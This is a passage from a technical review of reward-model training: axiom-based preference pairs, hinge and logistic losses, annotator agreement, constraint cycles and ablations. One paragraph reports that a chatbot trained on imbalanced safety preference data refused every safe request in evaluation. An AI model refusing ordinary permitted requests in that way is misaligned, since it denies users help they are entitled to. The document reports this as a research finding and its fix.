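| Groundedness | Open-book answer | Closed-book answer |
| Truthfulness | Open-book answer; closed-book answer | Open-book answer with corrupted facts |
| Relevant against irrelevant evidence | Answer from relevant passages | Answer from irrelevant passages |
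| Thoroughness | Combination of the two most upvoted answers | Human answer with fewer votes than both |

Each row yields the inequality f(x, preferred) > f(x, dispreferred).

The relevance pairs avoid the likely weakness of the random words. For each question, the team found the ten most similar questions in the Stack Exchange data, leaving out near-paraphrases, and took off-topic answers from those questions, sampling them in proportion to the answers' votes. The off-topic answer is therefore usually one that people liked, with the length, style and links of a good answer. To rank it below an on-topic answer, the network has to compare the answer with the question. It could not learn this from the usefulness pairs, because answers on Stack Exchange are nearly always on topic.

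To corrupt an answer, ChatGPT broke the open-book answer into separate claims, falsified each one and wrote the results up as a fluent text. Simpler prompts worked less well because the model tended to resist producing false information. The corrupted answer has to lose to two others, as Rosset and colleagues specified in their definitions:

f(x, open-book) > f(x, corrupted)
f(x, closed-book) > f(x, corrupted)

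The first compares a text with an altered copy of itself, as in the 2019 work. The second compares answers from different sources, so the network cannot satisfy it just by detecting which words have changed.

The axiom on evidence yields even more inequalities, seven for each question. Its questions come from MS MARCO, whose passages have relevance labels. ChatGPT had to write the worse answer using only passages that scored below a relevance threshold. The team also added two relevant and two irrelevant passages to the training data as if they were answers. The answer written from relevant evidence must rank above the answer written from irrelevant evidence and both irrelevant passages, and each relevant passage must rank above each irrelevant one.

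A combined answer could be just its two sources pasted together. To filter out such answers, the team added up the share of each source's word sequences that reappeared in the combined answer, and kept answers with totals between 0.35 and 1.85. If 95% of each source's sequences reappear, the total is 1.90 and the answer is removed. But an answer that copies one source in full and uses nothing from the other has a total of 1.00, so it passes.

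Unlike the 2019 loss, this one has no term weights. Every pair enters as max(0, m − D), so the frequency of each type of pair acts as its weight. The training data had 905,000 Stack Exchange questions with votes and off-topic answers, and 44,000 questions from MS MARCO. Of these questions, 50,000 had a corrupted answer for the truthfulness axiom, 35,000 had open-book and closed-book answers for the groundedness axiom, and 69,000 had a combined answer. The team sampled questions uniformly, so about one in 19 included a truthfulness comparison. On average, this is comparable to giving every question a truthfulness term weighted at about 0.05.

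### One question written out

Suppose a Stack Exchange question has three human answers, A₁, A₂ and A₃, with 60, 20 and 6 votes. It also has an off-topic answer, a corrupted answer and a combination of A₁ and A₂. Two more answers, one closed-book and one open-book, are included because the corrupted answer has to rank below both. The axiom on evidence adds nothing here because it uses questions from MS MARCO.

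Let the network currently give these scores:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| A₁ (60 votes) | 1.1 |
| A₂ (20 votes) | 0.8 |
| A₃ (6 votes) | 0.2 |
| Off-topic | 0.0 |
| Closed-book | 0.9 |
| Open-book | 1.0 |
| Corrupted | 0.8 |
| Combined | 0.4 |

The vote margins are base-10 logarithms of the vote ratios, and pairs that include a machine-written answer have a constant margin of 0.25. Rosset and colleagues did not give a margin for a human answer paired with an off-topic one, so the table's value of 0.25 for that pair is an assumption.

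| Axiom | Inequality | Margin m | Score gap D | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | A₁ > A₂ | 0.48 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Usefulness | A₂ > A₃ | 0.52 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Usefulness | A₁ > A₃ | 1.00 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Relevance | A₁ > off-topic | not stated | 1.1 | 0 |
| Relevance | A₂ > off-topic | not stated | 0.8 | 0 |
| Relevance | A₃ > off-topic | not stated | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Relevance | Closed-book > off-topic | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0 |
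| Relevance | Open-book > off-topic | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Groundedness | Open-book > closed-book | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Truthfulness | Closed-book > corrupted | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Truthfulness | Open-book > corrupted | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Thoroughness | Combined > A₃ | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The summed loss is

Σ max(0, m − D) = 0.18 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.73

Every pair is in the right order, but seven of the twelve are still active. (Read literally, "any answer to the question" would also put the combined answer, and even the corrupted one, above the off-topic answer. The team's tests with annotators include no such pairs, so the list leaves them out.)

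The vote formula could not supply the missing margin for off-topic answers. An answer to a related question may have 200 votes from readers of that question, while A₃ has 6. The formula would then give A₃ a margin of log₁₀(6/200), or −1.52, over the off-topic answer, so the loss would be zero even if the off-topic answer scored 1.5 higher. Such cases would be common because the sampling favours off-topic answers with many votes.

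The groundedness term pushes the closed-book answer's score down, below the open-book answer's, and the truthfulness term pushes it up, above the corrupted answer's, so the two effects cancel. The two inequalities can both hold, and when they do, the open-book answer scores at least 0.5 above the corrupted one, which is twice the margin required for that pair.

No loss term compares the combined answer with A₁ or A₂, the two answers it was made from. The principle is that a combination should be more thorough than either source, but the team used those comparisons only for evaluation. The loss can therefore reach zero even when the combined answer scores below both sources. For example, scores of 1.25 for A₁, 0.77 for A₂, 0.50 for the combined answer, 0.25 for A₃ and 0 for the off-topic answer satisfy every inequality that involves these answers, although the combined answer is 0.75 below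 A₁. Whether the network ranks the combined answer above its sources depends on how it generalizes from other questions. If a question has only two human answers, no thoroughness inequality compares the combined answer with a human answer.

### Do people agree with the inequalities?

Before training, Rosset and colleagues checked whether people preferred the answer ranked higher under each axiom. The annotators followed written definitions of the principles and could not mark a tie. If they chose the intended answer less than 70% of the time, the team removed that type of pair from the training data. GPT-4 judged the same pairs for comparison.

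| Pair | Pairs judged | Annotators agreed (%) | GPT-4 agreed (%) | Passes the 70% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most upvoted > worst human answer | 134 | 79.1 | 94.0 | Yes |
| Most upvoted > off-topic | 422 | 73.9 | 93.1 | Yes |
| Closed-book > off-topic | 422 | 85.5 | 93.5 | Yes |
| Open-book > off-topic | 422 | 83.9 | 97.8 | Yes |
| Open-book > closed-book | 556 | 57.4 | 71.2 | No |
| Open-book > worst human answer | 134 | 88.8 | 91.0 | Yes |
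| Most upvoted > corrupted | 556 | 61.0 | 87.2 | No |
| Closed-book > corrupted | 556 | 71.9 | 89.7 | Yes |
| Open-book > corrupted | 556 | 74.5 | 93.2 | Yes |
| Relevant > irrelevant evidence | 200 | 89.0 | 91.6 | Yes |
| Combined > most upvoted | 249 | 80.3 | 77.5 | Yes |
| Combined > second most upvoted | 52 | 82.7 | 87.6 | Yes |

Open-book answers beat closed-book ones only 57.4% of the time, so the pair that defines the groundedness axiom fails the rule. The axiom stays in the training data through other pairs, in which the open-book answer has to beat an off-topic answer or the worst human one. But people also preferred closed-book answers to both of those more than 80% of the time, so these pairs teach the network that ChatGPT's answers are better than off-topic or unpopular ones, whether or not ChatGPT had evidence. The network has to learn about evidence mainly from the MS MARCO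 pairs, where agreement was 89%.

Removing the groundedness pair lowers the summed loss in the example from 0.73 to 0.58. The open-book answer no longer has to score higher than the closed-book one, so each needs to score only 0.25 above the corrupted answer.

The 70% rule is harder to justify for corrupted answers than for open-book answers. Rosset and colleagues attributed the weak open-book result to ChatGPT already knowing enough to answer many of the questions, which made the search results redundant. In that case, the two answers are about equally good, and dropping the pair is sensible. But a corrupted answer is false by construction, and annotators who preferred it may have missed the errors. If so, the rule removes an inequality because annotators made the mistake that the axiom was meant to correct.

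With that pair removed, none of the listed inequalities compares a corrupted answer with a human one. In the example, the loss would be zero even if the closed-book and open-book answers both scored 5 and the corrupted answer scored 4.75, far above the most upvoted human answer at 1.25. Keeping the pair would have prevented this, but it would have contradicted many of the annotators.

Some of the other results were close to the 70% threshold. The 71.9% for closed-book over corrupted answers has a standard error of 1.9 points, so a second sample could have fallen below it. The 73.9% for relevance comes only from the most upvoted answers, but the axiom covers any answer to the question. Agreement would probably be lower for answers with few votes, and might fall below the threshold.

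For the thoroughness axiom, the check compared the combined answer with its two source answers, which training left out. It did not test the pair used in training, the combined answer against a lower-voted one. The results still make that pair's ordering plausible, since people who prefer the combination to the best human answer are likely to prefer it to a worse one.

If the team had applied the same threshold to GPT-4's choices, every pair in the table would have passed. A developer who replaced the annotators with GPT-4 would have kept both pairs that people rejected, which might have been right for one pair and wrong for the other.

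### Ranked rules fitted with a hinge loss

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used a hinge loss with a different kind of axiom in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wrote rules for how a chatbot should respond to unsafe requests and to safe requests that look unsafe. They split the rules into simple statements that are true or false of a response, such as "it contains an apology", "it judges the user" or "it complies with the request". The rules rank responses by which statements are true. When the chatbot should refuse a request, a short, polite refusal ranks above a judgmental one, which ranks above a response with disallowed content.

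A language model estimates the probability φᵢ that each statement is true. Instead of training a new preference model on the ranked responses, the team kept an existing one, f, and added a weighted sum of the probabilities to its score:

R(x, y) = f(x, y) + Σ aᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

The weights aᵢ minimise the loss max(0, 1 − [R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)]) over all pairs that the rules ranked. Some of the φᵢ are broader probabilities, for example that a response is ideal or contains disallowed content. Each type of request had 18 to 23 weights, so fitting them took a few minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per type, each with four synthetic responses, were enough for a low error rate.

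The fixed margin of 1 sets how decisively the rules override the preference model f, because f is frozen and training cannot rescale the whole reward to suit the margin. Suppose f was trained only for helpfulness and scores a response with disallowed content 2 points above a good refusal. The rules then have to favor the refusal by 3 points, 2 to cancel f's preference and 1 for the margin. If someone doubled all of f's scores and kept the margin at 1, the rules would have to favor the refusal by 5 points, and its final lead of 1 would be half as large relative to f's scores.

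The team also tried hand-set weights. One version used weights that ran in steps from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for disallowed content, and another used weights ten times as large. The table gives results, in percent, for a medium-sized chatbot after reinforcement learning.

| Rule weights | No disallowed content | No refusal of safe requests | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted with the hinge loss | 94.5 | 93.7 | 76.7 |
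| By hand, from 1 to −1 | 96.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| By hand, from 10 to −10 | 98.6 | 87.7 | 67.5 |

(The paper's appendix appears to swap the headings of the first two columns. The order here agrees with its text.)

The smaller weights gave an ideal refusal a lead of only 0.67 over one with a minor style flaw, which may have been too little to outweigh f. Multiplying the weights by ten corrected the style but made the chatbot refuse safe requests more often. The fitted weights had the best balance, although the hand-set ones were slightly safer.

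Mu and colleagues kept the rules out of the preference model's training data because of a problem in an earlier attempt. They had trained a preference model on human comparisons that followed the same policy, and the resulting chatbot refused every safe request in their evaluation. Only a third of the examples with safe requests included a refusal as a bad response, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. In the terms of the worked question, the policy contained the inequality "helpful answer > refusal" for safe requests, but the training pairs rarely included it. The safety data made up only 1% of the preference data, but the imbalance was enough to cause the excessive refusals. The team fixed the problem by inserting refusals among the rejected responses.

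Adding the rules directly to the reward avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the model that checks the statements. The largest model tested was right 93.6% of the time on responses the researchers had labelled, the next largest 74.8% and the smallest 43.8%. Writing the rules also takes work. *AutoRule* (2025) describes a way to reduce some of that work by extracting rules from preference data through a language model's chain of reasoning.

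### Pairs built from principles, including ties

More recent work still constructs pairs but does not always use the hinge loss. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model identify the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factuality or relevance. The language model then rewrote answers to improve or damage one quality while changing as little else as possible. The reward model has to score an improved answer above the original, and the original above a damaged one. This is close to the corrupted answers of 2023, but it improves answers as well as damaging them, and it works for any quality the language model can identify.

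The researchers also built pairs that should tie by placing two answers to one question under an unrelated question. Neither answer is relevant there, so length and tidier formatting should make no difference, and the target preference probability is one half. If the network has learned to reward length, the loss on these pairs penalises it, even though the pairs don't identify length as the problem. The 2023 relevance axiom ranks every off-topic answer below the on-topic ones but doesn't specify how two off-topic answers compare.

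A margin hinge loss handles ties poorly because, as with an evenly split vote, it is flat when the score gap is between −m and m, so it doesn't pull the scores together. The logistic loss with a target of one half is minimized only at a gap of zero. At a gap of 2, its gradient with respect to the gap is 0.38, so training shrinks the gap. Srivastava and colleagues based their model on Bradley-Terry, which suits ties because its loss is logistic.

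They filtered the constructed pairs with a model instead of a survey, keeping those on which an ordinary reward model was uncertain or wrong. The method improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. This filter cannot detect pairs that people would reject. If the rewriting model damages an answer in a way that readers don't mind, the reward model will probably be uncertain about the pair, so the filter will keep it.

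All these methods produce one number per response, which Rosset and colleagues listed as a limitation of their own model. A low score does not show whether the answer was false, off topic or incomplete. *RLBFF* (2025) avoids this by giving the reward model a principle along with the prompt and response, and training it to predict "Yes" or "No". The reward is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No", so a developer can get a separate score for each principle. A developer who needs a single reward for training still has to decide how to weight those scores.

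*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) uses the word "axiom" for a condition on the trained model. It treats each principle as a voter that judges pairs of responses. If the principles are unanimous, so that one response is more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another, that response should get a higher fitted reward. Pairwise training does not ensure this. In the earlier example with 100 labels, the logistic loss ranked C above B, although the only label on that pair ranked B higher.

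## Conflicts between inequalities and the measured effect of each axiom

Sensible axioms can contradict one another. Suppose a developer adds a rule that an answer with links to sources should beat an answer without links. Applied literally, this rule ranks an off-topic answer full of links above a closed-book answer that has none. Truthfulness ranks the closed-book answer above the corrupted one. Relevance, also applied literally, ranks the corrupted answer above the off-topic one because the corrupted answer addresses the question. These rankings form a cycle, so no set of scores can satisfy all three rules.

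### Cycles and chains

To find such conflicts, draw a point for each answer to one question and, for each pair, an arrow from the preferred answer to the dispreferred one. Label the arrow with the pair's margin. An arrow from a to b with margin m then stands for

f(a) − f(b) ≥ m

Computer scientists call a set of such inequalities a system of difference constraints. In their algorithms lecture slides *Shortest Paths II*, Demaine and Leiserson (2005) prove under what condition such a system has a solution. They write each constraint as an upper limit, so their negative cycles and shortest paths correspond to positive cycles and longest chains here.

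Free scores, which can take any value, can satisfy all the inequalities if and only if no cycle of arrows has a positive total margin. Adding up the inequalities around a cycle cancels every score and leaves 0 ≥ the total margin, which is false if the total is positive. If no cycle has a positive total, scoring each answer by the largest total margin along any chain of arrows that starts from it satisfies every inequality, because when an arrow with margin m runs from a to b, the largest total from a is at least m more than the largest total from b.

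*Applications of Graphs With Negative Edge Costs*, a companion page to a Java textbook, uses the same theorem to schedule events that must be a minimum number of days apart. Adding a constant to every date keeps the schedule valid, just as adding a constant to every score for a prompt preserves the gaps between scores. The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds a solution or detects a conflict in time proportional to the number of answers times the number of pairs, which is negligible for one prompt.

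If all margins are positive, any cycle is a conflict. Upper limits on the gap can create conflicts even when the order is consistent. With the thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 from the ordinal model described earlier, "better" means a gap between 1.5 and 3, and "slightly better" means a gap between 0.5 and 1.5. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and A is only slightly better than C, the first two labels require a gap of at least 3 between A and C, but the third limits it to 1.5. This upper limit corresponds to an arrow from C back to A with margin −1.5, so the cycle totals 1.5 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1.5. A hinge loss has no upper limits, so it cannot produce such conflicts.

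A cycle also sets a minimum for the loss. Each hinge loss is at least m − D, and the gaps around a cycle add up to zero, so

summed hinge loss around a cycle ≥ total margin

With three margins of 0.25, as in the example with the links, the loss is at least 0.75. The network reaches this minimum if it gives all three answers the same score, because each pair then contributes 0.25. It also reaches the minimum if it satisfies two of the inequalities exactly and breaks the third, which then contributes the full 0.75. The loss therefore does not determine whether the network ties the three answers or breaks only one inequality.

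Without cycles, the longest chain sets the smallest possible spread between the highest and lowest scores. In the worked Stack Exchange question, with its eight answers and twelve inequalities, the longest chain runs from the 60-vote answer through the 20-vote and 6-vote answers to the off-topic one. With a margin of 0.25 for the off-topic answer, its length is

0.48 + 0.52 + 0.25 = 1.25

The example's scores ranged from 0 to 1.1, so at least one pair had to fall short of its margin. Demaine and Leiserson use the same calculation to pack the parts of a computer chip into the smallest width that keeps them a minimum distance apart.

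Extra human answers with vote counts between 6 and 60 would not lengthen this chain, because the log-vote margins would add up to the same total. But each constant margin adds to the total, so if the developer also required the combined answer to beat the 60-vote answer by 0.25, the minimum spread would rise to 1.50. With β = 0.5, reinforcement learning would then multiply the odds of the top answer over the bottom one by about 20 instead of about 12.

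The pairs that Rosset and colleagues describe contain no cycles. Within each question, they rank combined, open-book and closed-book answers above less popular, off-topic or corrupted ones, never the reverse. The inequalities are therefore consistent, so any interference between the axioms must come from the network and its training.

### Margin, term weight and sampling share

A developer has three ways to adjust competing axioms. If pairs of type t make up a share qₜ of the training pairs and their loss has weight wₜ, the expected loss is

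Σ qₜ · wₜ · (average of max(0, m − D) over pairs of type t)

Share and weight matter here only through their product, so tripling the number of pairs of one type relative to the others has the same expected effect as giving that type a weight of 3. The margin determines when each pair stops contributing to the loss.

In a cycle, the axiom with the smallest product of share and weight is violated. Suppose these products are 1 for truthfulness, 1 for relevance and 0.9 for the rule about links. The loss is lowest when the closed-book answer scores 0.25 above the corrupted one and 0.50 above the off-topic one, which fully reverses the order required by the rule about links. That rule's deficit is 0.75, so the total loss is 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. Raising its margin from 0.25 to 1 increases the loss to 1.35 but leaves the best scores unchanged, because the margin does not affect which product is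 smallest.

If one type of pair is much more numerous than another, it can unintentionally get much more weight in the loss. In the 2023 data, a Stack Exchange question had an average of 3.4 human answers, which form about 4 vote pairs, and 37 off-topic answers. Pairing every human answer with every off-topic one would give about 126 relevance pairs, some 30 times the number of vote pairs. The team sampled off-topic answers during training but did not report how many per question, so the actual ratio is unknown. The margin limits the imbalance, because relevance pairs stop contributing to the loss once the off-topic answers score far enough below the others. But if the loss is averaged over all pairs, as in PyTorch's default, those inactive pairs still count in the average and reduce the weight of each vote pair.

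Sampling a group of pairs more often and giving its loss more weight can produce the same expected gradient, but the variance can differ greatly, as An, Ying and Zhu (2020) showed in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*. Suppose truthfulness pairs make up 5% of the data, and the developer wants them to supply half of the expected loss gradient. The developer can sample them half the time, or multiply their loss by 10 and the loss of all other pairs by 0.53. If the two groups' gradients for a score are equal in size and opposite in sign, the paper's formulas give a variance of 1 for sampling and 5.3 for weighting.

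In one simulation, the loss had a better and a worse minimum, and the group that favoured the better one was underrepresented in the data. Starting near the better minimum, stochastic gradient descent jumped to the worse one within a few steps with weighting but stayed there with resampling. These examples were one-dimensional and used plain stochastic gradient descent, so the results may not carry over fully to a transformer trained with Adam.

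Resampling risks overfitting, because a developer would have to repeat each question that had a corrupted answer nine or ten times for those questions to fill half of a pass through the 2023 data.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper behind the HH dataset, tested how the data mix and the loss weight affect the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers held the total at 42,000 comparisons and varied the share of harmlessness pairs from 0% to 100%. Models trained on only one type of pair did significantly worse than chance on the other. In a separate test, raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness pairs by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model but only 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one. The researchers suggested that larger models were better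 at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones, which would let them apply a different standard to each.

### What each axiom added in 2023

Rosset and colleagues measured the effect of their axioms by adding them one at a time to the training of T5-base, their 220-million-parameter model. They trained every version for 16,000 steps. In the table, "evidence" means the pairs built from relevant and irrelevant MS MARCO passages. The last column gives agreement with the majority of annotators on pairs of machine-written answers to 500 difficult research questions.

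| Training pairs | Stack Exchange, MRR | MS MARCO, MRR | WebGPT, pair accuracy | Research questions, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | 31.2 | 3.9 | 51.1 | 38.3 |
| + relevance | 64.3 | 16.1 | 55.7 | 34.2 |
| + groundedness | 65.5 | 9.7 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| + truthfulness | 65.3 | 9.4 | 55.4 | not reported |
| + evidence | 65.8 | 25.0 | 58.6 | 65.9 |
| + thoroughness | 64.6 | 23.1 | 58.1 | 66.8 |

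The largest jump, from 31.2 to 64.3 on Stack Exchange, comes from the relevance pairs. The team selected the test's decoys in the same way as the off-topic answers in the training pairs, so the test measures the skill trained by those pairs. The skill transferred to Reddit, which was not in the training data. MRR on the forum "Explain Like I'm Five" rose from 11.1 to 54.5, again with off-topic decoys. In the WebGPT pairs, both answers come from an assistant responding to the question. Accuracy on these pairs rose only from 51.1% to 55.7%, which is below the 56.7% achieved by always choosing the longer answer.

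The evidence pairs raised MRR on MS MARCO from 9.4 to 25.0. They had a similar advantage here because they include passages from that dataset, but the gain is still notable because those passages were a small share of the data. Training ran for 16,000 steps in just under one pass, so each step used almost 60 questions, of which only two or three came from MS MARCO. Before training on these pairs, the network ranked passages worse than the keyword formula BM25, which scores 18.4.

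On the research questions, the model trained on votes alone agreed with people less often than chance. It tended to prefer answers from weaker language models. When it ranked seven answers to each question, those from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, had an average reciprocal rank of 0.67, and GPT-4's had 0.22. Adding relevance pairs lowered agreement to 34.2%, and then adding groundedness pairs raised it to 56.5%. But the groundedness pairs were also the first training data to include ChatGPT's answers, so the gain may come from training on machine-written text ranked above off-topic answers, regardless of whether ChatGPT had evidence. Training on pairs that rank closed-book answers above off-topic ones, without any open-book answers, would have tested this.

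Most of the published percentages for these questions are multiples of 0.4, which suggests about 250 pairs for each of nine comparisons and a standard error of about 1 point across all nine. The final model's lead over GPT-4's 65.4% is therefore small, as is the 0.9-point gain from thoroughness. GPT-4 also called a tie on 8.9% of pairs. If those ties were counted as errors, counting half of them as correct would raise its score to almost 70%.

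Truthfulness is the hardest axiom to assess. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy on held-out corrupted answers, although its data summary lists 2,000 test questions for them. It also doesn't report agreement on the research questions for this stage, but agreement probably fell, because the average reciprocal rank dropped from 0.47 to 0.32 for GPT-4's answers and rose from 0.24 to 0.41 for text-davinci-003's. Those questions may be a poor test of truthfulness, because annotators flagged at most 13% of any system's answers as inaccurate but up to 46% as too broad.

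### How later axioms changed an earlier result

The clearest interference concerns open-book and closed-book answers. The next table gives the share of held-out pairs in which the model scored the open-book answer higher, first without and then with the evidence behind that answer as an extra input. The last column shows how much the evidence changed the open-book answer's score on average.

| Training pairs | Accuracy without evidence | Accuracy with evidence | Change in score |
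|---|---|---|---|
| Votes alone | 70.0 | 64.0 | −0.18 |
| + relevance | 77.7 | 53.9 | −0.55 |
| + groundedness | 76.4 | 69.5 | −0.06 |
| + truthfulness | 71.3 | 22.8 | −0.38 |
| + evidence | 55.1 | 73.7 | +0.06 |
| + thoroughness | 53.4 | 79.0 | +0.09 |

Without evidence, accuracy fell from 76.4% with groundedness pairs to 53.4% with all the axioms. Truthfulness accounts for 5 points of the fall and the evidence pairs for 16. If the team applied its 70% rule as described, no training pair compared an open-book answer with a closed-book one, so nothing in the training pairs directly enforced the ordering between them.

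The other pairs may have worked against it. A corrupted answer is a rewritten open-book answer, so a network that learns to score closed-book answers above corrupted ones may also give low scores to accurate open-book answers, which look similar. The evidence pairs add bad answers that ChatGPT also wrote from passages. Whether such an answer is good depends on the passages, so the network has little basis for scoring it without them. This would explain why accuracy fell without the evidence and rose with it. After the last two additions, supplying the evidence finally raised the open-book answer's score, as intended.

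The lower figure of 53.4% isn't necessarily worse than 76.4%, because annotators preferred the open-book answer only 57.4% of the time. This comparison is loose, since the annotators judged Stack Exchange questions, while the paper's data summary lists MS MARCO as the source of the test pairs. At the truthfulness stage, the network was given the evidence but scored the open-book answer higher in only 22.8% of pairs, which is harder to defend.

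A 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on all the axioms scored 74.3% without evidence and 72.1% with it. Like Anthropic's larger models, it handled competing aims better than the small model did, although it was also a different kind of network and made less use of the evidence.

### What adding axioms one at a time cannot separate

Each result depends on which axioms were already present. The five axioms can be added to the vote pairs in 32 combinations, and the team reported on six. Adding truthfulness pairs to the relevance and groundedness pairs lowered WebGPT accuracy by 2.2 points, but truthfulness might have helped if the evidence pairs had been added first. Leaving out one axiom at a time would have taken only four more runs, because the model without thoroughness already existed.

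The share of each pair type also changed at every stage. Groundedness, truthfulness and thoroughness added answers to existing Stack Exchange questions, which gave some questions more pairs without displacing other questions. The evidence pairs added new questions, which took about 5% of the question places available in the fixed number of training steps. A drop after an addition could therefore come from the effect of the new pairs themselves or from the smaller share of old ones. Rosset and colleagues fixed the number of steps to control for the size of the data, but this doesn't control for its composition.

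A cleaner test would add the same number of pairs each time and vary only their content, for example by replacing the truthfulness pairs with an equal number of extra pairs that rank a closed-book answer above an off-topic one. Varying one axiom's share of a fixed total, as Anthropic did with harmlessness, would show how much of its effect comes from the number of pairs. Repeating runs with different random seeds would also help, since several of the changes are only a point or two.

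### One score or one for each principle

Even after a perfect ablation, the finished model would still give each answer a single score. Rosset and colleagues suggested that a separate reward for each axiom, or the probability that an answer violates it, could be more useful. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) extends this objection to single scores to language models that judge with a single grade, and proposes scoring answers against explicit criteria.

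Separate scores would also remove the cycle in the example with the links. One linear layer could satisfy the truthfulness inequality, another the relevance inequality and a third the rule about links, all with zero loss. But reinforcement learning usually needs one number. If the layers share a transformer and the developer combines their scores with fixed weights aᵢ, then

Σ aᵢ(wᵢ · h) = (Σ aᵢwᵢ) · h

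where wᵢ is the weight vector of layer i. The result is again a single linear score, so it must break at least one of the three rules. The developer chooses which one through the weights aᵢ and can change that choice without retraining the network. *ENCORE* (2025) describes this design for safety, with one rating for each rule and a layer of fixed weights to combine them.

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) states that its training algorithm receives only the weighted sum of the criterion scores, so a missing element lowers the reward by its weight times the lost points. The judge scores each criterion separately, so a developer can still see which one a response failed.

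Training a model to predict separate scores can improve its combined score by giving the shared network more to learn from. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two linear layers on one transformer. One produced a preference score and was trained with the logistic loss on 40,000 pairs. The other predicted human ratings of qualities such as correctness and verbosity and was trained with a squared-error loss on 20,000 rated responses from HelpSteer2.

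With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the average predicted rating scored 66.0 on RewardBench when the ratings layer was trained alone and 79.9 when it was trained together with the preference score. Part of this gain may come from the extra 40,000 pairs. The preference score also improved, from 64.2 to 71.0 in a test with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. *Pragma-VL* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a model that judges responses to text and images. The model had higher pair accuracy when it was trained on helpfulness, harmlessness and a weighted total together than when it was trained on a single score.

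The method of combining the scores still has a large effect. Zhang and colleagues used a plain average, which gives verbosity as much weight as correctness. When they instead trained a small network to choose the weights for each prompt, the Mistral model's RewardBench score rose from 79.9 to 89.0. The network learned to choose these weights from ordinary preference pairs, so the trade-off between principles again came from labels that don't include the reasons for a preference.

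They also proved that a high preference score guarantees a minimum average rating, up to an error term ε. This guarantee may be empty in practice because the proof assumes that the transformer's output vectors are bounded. That assumption already bounds both scores, so some large enough ε would satisfy the inequality for any two linear layers.

Ratings have an advantage over axiom pairs for finding out what is wrong with an answer. Pairs leave the level of the scores arbitrary, so a low truthfulness score does not by itself mean that an answer is false. To report that an answer violates an axiom, the model needs examples labelled as true or false, or ratings on a scale with a fixed meaning. Constructing the pairs already provides some of these labels, since the developer knows which answers ChatGPT corrupted.

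## Margin losses compared with the plain logistic loss

Developers who have settled on their pairs still have to choose a loss, and the usual alternative to a margin loss is the plain logistic loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, compared the two along with six other losses. They trained Gemma-2-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters, on the same 80,000 or so pairs each time, and tested the results on RewardBench. Besides the logistic loss and the hinge loss max(0, m − D), they tried:

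- *Margin mean squared error*, (D − m)².
- *Cross-entropy*, −log sigmoid(f(x, y⁺)) − log[1 − sigmoid(f(x, y⁻))], which classifies each response separately as good or bad.
- *Temperature*, the logistic loss with D divided by a constant T.
- *Focal loss*, the logistic loss times [1 − sigmoid(D)]^γ, which gives a pair less weight as its gap grows.
- *Focal loss with penalty*, which reduces the weight only of correctly ordered pairs.
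- *Tempered log*, a bounded version of the logistic loss that hardly pushes on badly misordered pairs.

| Loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain logistic | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 | 93.8 |
| Temperature | 94.3 | 91.7 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 93.7 |
| Focal | 94.3 | 91.8 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | 93.9 | 91.5 | 92.0 | 96.5 | 93.4 |
| Hinge | 94.1 | 90.2 | 92.6 | 96.3 | 93.3 |
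| Tempered log | 96.4 | 87.4 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 92.9 |
| Margin mean squared error | 90.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 74.9 | 87.3 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 87.6 |

The plain logistic loss had the highest average but did not score highest in any category. Its lead over the hinge loss was half a point, about the standard error of each average.

Dividing D by the temperature T changes the unit of the scores, much as a fixed m does in the hinge loss, and otherwise affects only how fast the gaps grow at a given learning rate. Yet the chat score fell from 95.8 to 94.3, nearly as low as the hinge loss's 94.1. This suggests that much of the difference could come from training conditions.

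Liu and colleagues reported neither the value of the margin m nor any repeated runs. They gave one learning rate for the 27-billion-parameter model and did not mention retuning it for each loss. Since the margin and learning rate interact, a different m might have closed or widened the gap.

RewardBench's maintainers also told the team that about 5,000 training prompts might match prompts in the benchmark. When the team removed the affected pairs and retrained with the plain loss, the average score rose from 93.8 to 94.3. A rise after decontamination is odd, and this one is as large as the plain loss's lead over the hinge loss.

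The choice of data made a much larger difference. The same model scored 88.1 when trained on an older collection of 700,000 pairs and 96.3 on a more heavily filtered set of 66,000, though the researchers weren't sure whether the higher score reflected overfitting. Nearly three quarters of the 80,000 pairs matched the best of five responses with the worst, as scored by another reward model. The losses might compare differently on data with more pairs of responses that are close in quality.

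### A margin as a target

Margin mean squared error penalises gaps that are too large as well as gaps that are too small. With m = 1:

| Score gap D | Hinge loss | Margin mean squared error | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
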